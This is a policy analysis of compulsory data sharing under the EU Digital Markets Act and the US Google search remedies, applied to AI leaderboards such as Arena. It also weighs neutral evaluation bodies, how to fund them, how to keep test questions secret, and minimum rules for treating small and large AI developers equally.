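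Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to share ranking, query, click and view data from free and paid search with other search engines that ask for it. Google must offer the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and must anonymise users' personal data. The legal analysis *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) notes that Google is the only search company with this duty.

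Google began to offer a dataset in March 2024. PPC Land, an online advertising trade news site, found in the Commission's published reasoning that only one company had taken a licence, and that it had acquired only a small sample. Google had removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. It released the rest once a quarter, a quarter late, so the data was 4.5 months old on average. A complete quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

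The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and adopted binding rules on 16 July. The table compares these rules, as described in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, with Google's offer.

| Subject | Google's offer | Rules of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries Google removes | Those that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the same words | Those with rare terms, and unusually long ones |
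| Protection by grouping users | Figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had viewed it | Groups of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Google's extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
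| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |

Google must also remove names, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one user's queries to each other. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets, may not share it, and must pass an independent audit before receiving any of it and every year afterwards.

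Google argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant, not a search engine. The Commission replied that when a chatbot looks something up, its search component crawls, indexes and ranks web pages as any search engine does. AI companies can therefore get the data, but they may use it only to improve search and not to train general-purpose AI models.

Many small companies would not qualify for the data. An applicant needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. A similar threshold for Arena's data would exclude most university labs.

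Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's press release announcing the decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google challenged the decision in court in Luxembourg on 29 September 2026. It also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

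For the two years before the July decision, Google had a legal duty to share data, but it chose the filter, the delay and the price itself, and competitors got almost nothing. An evaluator with a general duty to share "conversation data" on fair terms could comply in the same way.

### The American remedies

In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The remedies in the court's *Final Judgment* (2025) require Google to give "qualified competitors" two kinds of data at marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more copy.

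The court requires Google to share two sets of data. One is a catalogue of its web index, which lists each page's address, when Google first found it and last crawled it, and a spam score. The other is the user data behind two of Google's models, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google has to supply the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often after that. Google does not have to disclose its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models.

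Five-year licences also let qualified competitors show Google's search results to their users, for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year. The limit then falls, so that competitors have to build their own search technology.

According to the District Court's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, a company qualifies only if it has a plan to invest and compete in or with Google's markets. A technical committee recommends which companies to certify. Under the licence, recipients may use the data to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. An AI company therefore has more freedom than under the EU's rules, but it still may not resell the data. In its brief on the judgment's wording, Google (2025) had asked for limits on resale, arguing that it would defeat the remedy's purpose and violate users' privacy.

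Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states gave notice on 3 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They want tougher remedies, including an end to Google's revenue-sharing payments to Apple and others for search, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July.

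Google asked the trial judge, Amit Mehta, to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeal. He refused in May because sharing was still months away, but left Google free to ask again. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The two sides have since asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

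### Whether shared data helps rivals

The best available estimate, from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), is that giving Microsoft Google's click-and-query data might have only a limited effect on market shares. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, they ran a field experiment with US desktop users to find out why people choose Google, then used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much extra data would improve the results of its search engine, Bing.

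Habit and mistaken beliefs mattered more. The researchers write in ProMarket that about a third of users never think about which search engine they prefer. When the researchers had users switch to Bing temporarily, 40% stayed with it. Of those who stayed, 44% said they had forgotten to switch back, so about 22% of the original group stayed for some other reason. In the study's economic model, correcting users' beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's market share by 15 percentage points.

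The result fits the diminishing returns in the auditors' experiment with Arena data. But Bing already has a great deal of data, so a much smaller search engine might gain more from Google's. Bing could also improve without gaining much market share, because many inattentive people might not notice. Companies that buy AI models by the request probably do notice improvements. On OpenRouter, small gains in capability are associated with large gains in use, so shared data that really improved a model might win more customers there than in web search.

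In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) measured the value of shared data more directly, through an experiment at a smaller search company that had been using the market leader's autocomplete suggestions. Over 108 days, they randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to a version of the service with or without those suggestions.

Arena could run a similar trial with developers. It could give ten small developers, chosen at random, all its recent prompts and votes for six months, and give another ten only the public data. It would compare how much each group's next models improved on tests outside Arena. With groups this small, the trial would detect only a large effect, about 1.25 times the usual variation between developers, but it would still be better evidence than one fine-tuned model scored by an AI judge.

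### Objections to compulsory sharing

Google's main objection to the EU order is privacy. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said people use Search for "their most personal questions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. In April, Google said its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission then revised the rules and had them tested externally. It also found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and had paid several respondents to take part, according to PPC Land. The payments make the number of critical responses a poor guide to independent opinion, but they don't refute the security team's result.

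Arena's prompts are harder to anonymise than search queries because they are often longer and may contain a user's code, a draft letter or a medical history. If Arena removed long prompts and rare words, as Google must, it would lose many of the prompts that developers find most useful. Arena warns users that it may share their conversations, and it removes personal data before sharing them. The present arrangement also raises privacy concerns, since prompts already go to developers' servers. A rule could limit how long developers keep them.

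Competitors might also use shared data instead of doing their own work. Google's *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* argues that the US remedies would discourage rivals from building their own products. Both orders address this risk with time limits, and the US order also lowers its cap on borrowed search results over time. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* argues, by contrast, that a monopolist without serious competition has less reason to invest in quality.

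Free riding on Arena would most likely involve the models' answers. A developer could train on the answers of stronger models and acquire some of the ability that their makers had paid to develop. Arena could publish prompts and votes without answers, but developers would then learn only which model won, not what users liked about its answer.

Compulsory sharing could also weaken the incentive to run evaluations. The EU's price normally covers only the extra cost of sharing, on the grounds that Google already earns money from the data in other ways. Arena sells evaluations, so the data is closer to being its product. Suppose it costs €1 million to collect a set of battles and €50,000 to prepare it for ten buyers. Under the EU's approach, each buyer would pay about €5,000, and Arena would have to raise the €1 million elsewhere. If the price included collection, each would pay €105,000, which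 many small developers could not afford. A public grant could cover the collection cost instead. Arena's founders did publish data when the site ran on donations, but on a much smaller scale.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit disclosure than to reject it entirely. In MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google describes giving confidential business information to competitors as a typical form of irreparable harm. The US court had already excluded algorithms and ranking signals from its data-sharing order. After a model's release, an evaluator could publish the number of privately tested variants and their scores without describing how the variants differed.

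### Whether any law reaches AI evaluation data

No law yet appears to require an AI developer or a leaderboard to share evaluation data with competitors. Article 6(11) covers data from Google Search, and the US judgment binds only Google. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their evaluations for regulators, but not to share the prompts or votes with rivals.

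The Commission's reasoning about chatbots could eventually extend the duty to their developers. If a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine when its developer requests data, it should also count as one when its developer has data to share. If the Commission designated a large chatbot as a search engine under the Digital Markets Act, its developer would have to share the same kinds of search data with competitors that Google does. That would cover some of the feedback a company gets from its own product, which is a larger source of data than any leaderboard, but it would not cover votes on Arena.

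Competition law is another possible route, but a slow one, because a court would first have to find that the data holder had broken the law. The US government sued Google in October 2020 and obtained the final judgment in December 2025. By comparison, a leading version of an AI model on OpenRouter typically loses half its market share within 12 weeks.

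## Whether neutral evaluation bodies would remove the advantage

Governments or independent organisations could run their own tests and give every developer the same access from the start, instead of making Arena share its data. The usual argument for this starts from a conflict of interest, since many of the AI developers Arena ranks are also its customers.

### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations. According to LMArena's *New Product*, buyers receive detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, samples of that feedback to check the results, and guaranteed delivery dates. The company offers the service to commercial labs and open-source teams, partly to help them improve their models.

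Arena's sales grew quickly. Felicis, one of its investors, expected revenue to pass $25 million by the end of 2025 and said that the world's leading model developers were already using the service. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

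Arena charges customers for the battles, votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra, so it earns more when developers test more. At 1,000 votes per variant, a developer that tests 27 variants buys nine times as many votes as one that tests three. If Arena charges for private tests this way, the critics' proposed cap of three variants would reduce its revenue, mostly from its largest customers. Those customers can also cut their spending at any time, and Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that the income is not recurring.

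Arena promises that money will not affect the ranking. It says that it evaluates every model by the same method, that "a sizable portion" of its sampling will always go to public and open-source models, and that open-weight developers and nonprofits can get flexible prices. The announcement gave neither the size of that portion nor the price of a test. According to IT之家, Arena argued when it announced its October funding that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it had begun to fill that role.

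Arena has a commercial reason to score models honestly, because developers pay for a ranking that other people believe. Nobody has produced evidence that Arena changed a score for a paying customer. Its conflict of interest is more likely to affect decisions that its testing policy leaves open, such as whose private tests come first when votes are scarce.

Credit ratings show how a similar arrangement can fail. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI developers who choose and pay their own evaluators put the same pressure on them to be lenient. Its four authors all work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from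 the rules the paper proposes.

Arena faces less of this pressure than the rating agencies did, because a developer that dislikes its rank has few comparable sites to turn to. One rival, Yupp, which let people use many models for free and sold evaluations to AI labs, announced its closure on 31 March 2026. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but had not found enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Having fewer rivals also leaves fewer options for a small developer that can't get enough tests from Arena. Yupp's failure suggests that a new evaluation body could not count on covering its costs by selling its results.

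### Three alternatives to Arena

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose public institutes that would write and maintain tests of AI, much as national laboratories maintain standards of measurement. Kalkar and colleagues prefer licensed verifiers, private or non-profit, that check whether an AI product meets set requirements. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed PeerBench, a site where contributors write secret tests and review one another's work.

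| Evaluator | Who pays | Who holds the questions | Who may submit | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Developers and other businesses | Arena, and developers that host their own models | Any developer, if there is capacity | The public for released models, only the developer for private tests |
| Public institute | Governments, possibly with others | The institute | Not specified | The public |
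| Licensed verifier | AI companies, through a compulsory fund | The verifier | Companies with products that lawmakers consider risky enough | The company and the verifier's overseer in full, the public in summary |
| PeerBench | Developers, with public money for academics | The contributors, until a test retires | Any genuine team | The public |

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, each of a verifier's findings would apply to one version of a product in one setting, so they would not rank products. A small developer could use a finding to convince a hospital that its product works there, but not to show that its model is better than a larger rival's. PeerBench could provide that comparison, and so could a public institute if it agreed to test the model.

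### Who would pay

A good test benefits many people who don't pay for it, including customers, regulators and rival developers. Suppose spending I million dollars on a test creates 20√I million dollars of value for society. Society's net gain is then largest at $100 million of spending. An organisation that could collect only half the value would stop at $25 million, because each further dollar spent would earn it less than a dollar. Esposito and Zhang prove a general version of this result and conclude that governments should fund tests as a public good.

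Esposito and Zhang also expect tests to become more expensive. As models improve, easy questions no longer distinguish the best ones, and few experts can write questions that do. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. People who worked on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people on the easiest quarter. The data shows that such experts are expensive now, but not how quickly their cost will rise as models improve. The company would also benefit if governments hired more of these experts.

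Kalkar and colleagues propose charging the companies instead. Every company that needs an evaluation would pay into a compulsory fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and verifiers would choose the verifier. A company could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it could not pick one itself. The administrator would pay for completed work whatever the result. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. Arena might break that rule, since it sells developers evaluations meant to help them improve.

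The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues contrast such compulsory fees with the voluntary funding of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta first put $130 million into an independent trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

The fee scale would matter a great deal to small developers. If two companies with annual revenues of $10 million and $10 billion each needed an evaluation that cost $500,000, equal fees would take 5% of the small company's revenue and 0.005% of the large one's. With fees in proportion to revenue, the small company would pay about $1,000 and the large one would pay the rest of the $1 million total. Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale but also want fees to reflect the amount of work, which would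 be less generous to a small company with a complicated product.

### Keeping questions secret and current

Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a test's live questions, which invites overfitting, and publishing how the organisation behind the test recruits experts, checks for leaks and retires old questions. The second kind of disclosure makes the organisation more accountable without revealing the questions.

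Their model illustrates how much exposing questions can reduce a test's usefulness. If a test loses 30% of its usefulness each year and new questions add 30 points a year, its usefulness settles at 100 points. If publishing the live questions raises the yearly loss to 50%, its usefulness settles at 60, and the organisers would need to write two-thirds more questions a year to get back to 100.

In PeerBench, a contributor submits a secret test with a digital fingerprint, which later proves that nobody changed it. PeerBench then runs the test on all registered models, and at least three reviewers rate its quality. Higher-rated tests count for more. When PeerBench retires a test, it publishes the questions, the models' answers and the reviews, so that small developers can practise on the same material as everyone else. The fingerprint cannot prove that the contributor kept the questions secret,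 because a contributor could sell them to a developer without changing them.

The prototype shares one of Arena's main weaknesses, because developers host their own models and so receive live questions. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that this could benefit a developer's next model until new tests have replaced all the ones the developer's earlier models took.

That could favour large developers indefinitely. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading labs. If PeerBench took four months to replace all its tests, a new model from such a lab would at first be scored only on tests that an older model from the lab had already taken. When the lab released its next model two months later, half of the tests would still be old ones. At least half of its newest model's score would always come from tests whose questions the lab, unlike a newcomer, had already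 received, although some would have arrived too late for training.

Wohnig and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. PeerBench could run every model in a sealed environment, so that developers never see live questions. Companies that keep their models' parameters secret may refuse, although the researchers suggest packaging the software to protect the parameters. PeerBench could instead test all registered models at the same time on new questions and never reuse them.

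Using each question once is fair but expensive. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that cost $500 each to write, and there are four rounds a year. Writing new questions for every round would cost $2 million a year, while replacing a quarter of them each round would cost $500,000. Scores from different rounds would also be harder to compare, and a developer that finished a model just after one round would have to wait for the next. PeerBench would therefore use both methods, although the prototype prioritizes immediate scores.

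### Who decides what the test measures

A company can change a ranking by influencing the choice of questions, without anyone altering a score. Suppose a large company's model scores 90 in coding and 60 in Swahili, while a small developer's model scores 80 in both. The small developer wins by 80 to 75 if the two subjects count equally. If coding counts for three-quarters of the total, the large company wins by 82.5 to 80. Esposito and Zhang point out that companies have more reason to seek this kind of influence as more depends on the results. That would also apply to an official test.

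The organisers can also bias a test by accident. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those models start with low scores, so a new model of equal ability looks better than them.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks can strengthen well-funded labs even when everyone involved behaves defensibly. The labs that can afford the most computing power are best placed to get high scores, which bring prestige, citations and trust. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language model tests, more than half of which used a disputed definition of the ability they were supposed to measure or didn't define it. Such a test could still reward the wrong things if a public institute owned it.

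Spreading control among many people makes capture harder but not impossible. PeerBench randomly assigns three reviewers to each test. If 10% of all reviewers secretly worked for one company, they would make up at least two of a test's reviewers about 3% of the time. If 30% did, this would happen about 22% of the time. PeerBench also rewards reviewers for agreeing with the consensus, so an honest reviewer would lose reputation when outvoted by two who worked for the company.

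The experience of African evaluators shows that people can contribute a great deal to a test without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects on African languages, institutions or users. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. They then judged how freely the African participants could choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work.

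| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| African team | Others | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Others | Others | Kenya's part in a joint multilingual test | None |

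The table omits two projects in which no African researcher had a role in design or analysis, and two that reviewed existing evidence without running any models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The more informative finding is that teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources never had more than partial independence.

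Computing power was not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on advanced chips for one study, and a philanthropic grant paid for the chip time. SAfriSenti, a South African university project, managed with its own hardware and some rented capacity, but its reliance on volunteers limited its size. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, depended on five separate short-term sources of computing. None of the twelve projects had permanent funding or equipment.

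An international network of government AI safety institutes carried out the three joint tests. In a February 2025 test in ten languages, Singapore's institute ran all the models and built the scoring tools, and Kenya's institute marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In a test of AI agents that July, the Kenyan researchers also wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing. The published records show that the institutes in charge ran those tasks, and they list no model runs by Kenya. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

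National wealth does not fully explain the countries' different roles. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in any of the three tests, while Australia, France and South Korea each ran models in at least one. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test.

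The study is mainly about evaluators, but one of its teams, the South African company Lelapa AI, is also a small developer. It trained and tested its own language model, InkubaLM, using free credits from Microsoft. A company like this would benefit less from a seat on a neutral body's committee than from being able to run the test itself, repeat it after changing its model, and publish the results.

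### Audits and outside tests promised in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. The commitments come from a voluntary accord with the White House. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the accord for leaving companies to regulate themselves.

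No small developer is on the list, and the audits concern the six companies' own safety controls. The audits would not give a start-up more votes on Arena or access to its rivals' evaluation data. Small developers avoid the cost of an audit but miss the detailed advice and credibility that may come with one. They may also find it harder to hire evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as small, with many links to the leading labs, and six very large companies will now be competing for them.

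The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but less definite. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A small developer could cite the promise when it asks for a test, but the wording doesn't oblige anyone to provide or pay for one.

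Recent American laws show the same split between compulsory rules for large companies and optional schemes for others. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits covering catastrophic risks. California has created a system for approving verifiers but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut will try out up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. This could disadvantage small developers that cannot afford verification.

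In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access to their models before release, with privileges similar to those of employees. These evaluators can see much more than someone with a public account, but the developer sets the terms of access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what evaluators may publish have already begun.

### When a public body tests models early

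A government institute can create unequal access itself by testing some companies' models before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to their new models, and it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Smaller developers had no such agreement, and none of the African projects in Adan and colleagues' study documented access to models before release.

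Institutes have good reason to start with the largest developers. The most capable models are the most likely to help someone make a biological weapon, and an institute should find out whether a model could do this before millions of people can use it. Giving every developer the same early test would occupy scarce staff with models that pose little risk.

The problem arises if the same institute also ranks models. Suppose its test has 1,000 questions, and a company tries ten equally good variants of its model before release, each answering about half correctly. Luck could inflate the best score by up to about 2.4 percentage points on average. The company could also learn which kinds of questions its model gets wrong and train on similar ones.

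An institute could both test models for safety and rank them if it kept the two jobs separate. Before release, it could tell a company about dangerous behaviour and how to reproduce it, but withhold scores on the questions used for ranking. It would then rank only the released version of the model, using new questions. The company would still benefit from the safety advice, which is the purpose of the safety test. To reduce the company's remaining advantage over other developers, the institute could publish general lessons once it was safe.

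Licensed verifiers would raise a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers give each company the full findings on its own system, then retest the system after the company has fixed any faults. A company with twenty evaluated products would receive twenty detailed reports, while a small developer with one product would receive one, or none if the law did not cover it, plus any summaries the verifiers published.

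### Minimum rules for equal treatment

Changing who owns the test would not be enough, because a public institute could repeat most of Arena's problems. The table lists the minimum rules for a body that ranks models.

| Rule | Advantage it would remove |
|---|---|
| Fees depend on a developer's size and buy no extra tests | Paying for more attempts or faster service |
| Any developer may enter, and the body publishes how many requests it refuses and why | Priority for well-known companies |
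| Each developer gets the same number of entries per round and names them before seeing any scores | Picking the luckiest of many variants |
| A score counts only questions that none of the developer's models has received before | Learning the questions from earlier tests |
| All entrants get equally detailed results on the same day | Earlier or better feedback |
| The tested model must be the one that customers can use | Tuning a special version for the test |
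| The body publishes its funding, its members' interests and how it chooses questions | Hidden influence over what the test measures |

A neutral evaluation body would have to count companies under common ownership as one developer, or a large company could get extra entries through its subsidiaries. It would also need to pay computing costs for developers below a certain size. Otherwise, a university lab with an open-weight model would have the same right to enter as Google but might not be able to afford it.

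Some of these rules conflict with what developers want. A limit on entries would prevent a company from getting feedback on promising variants, and fixed rounds would delay its results. The body could reduce both effects by releasing retired questions, on which any developer could test as many variants as it liked without affecting the official ranking.

Arena could adopt most of the rules without changing its owners, but giving every developer the same number of entries and not selling extra tests would conflict with how it earns money. A new body could adopt all the rules but would start without Arena's audience. If buyers and journalists kept looking at Arena first, a fair score from the new body would do little for a small developer's reputation. Governments could help by using the new body's results when they buy AI systems. The largest companies would still have the data from their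 own products.
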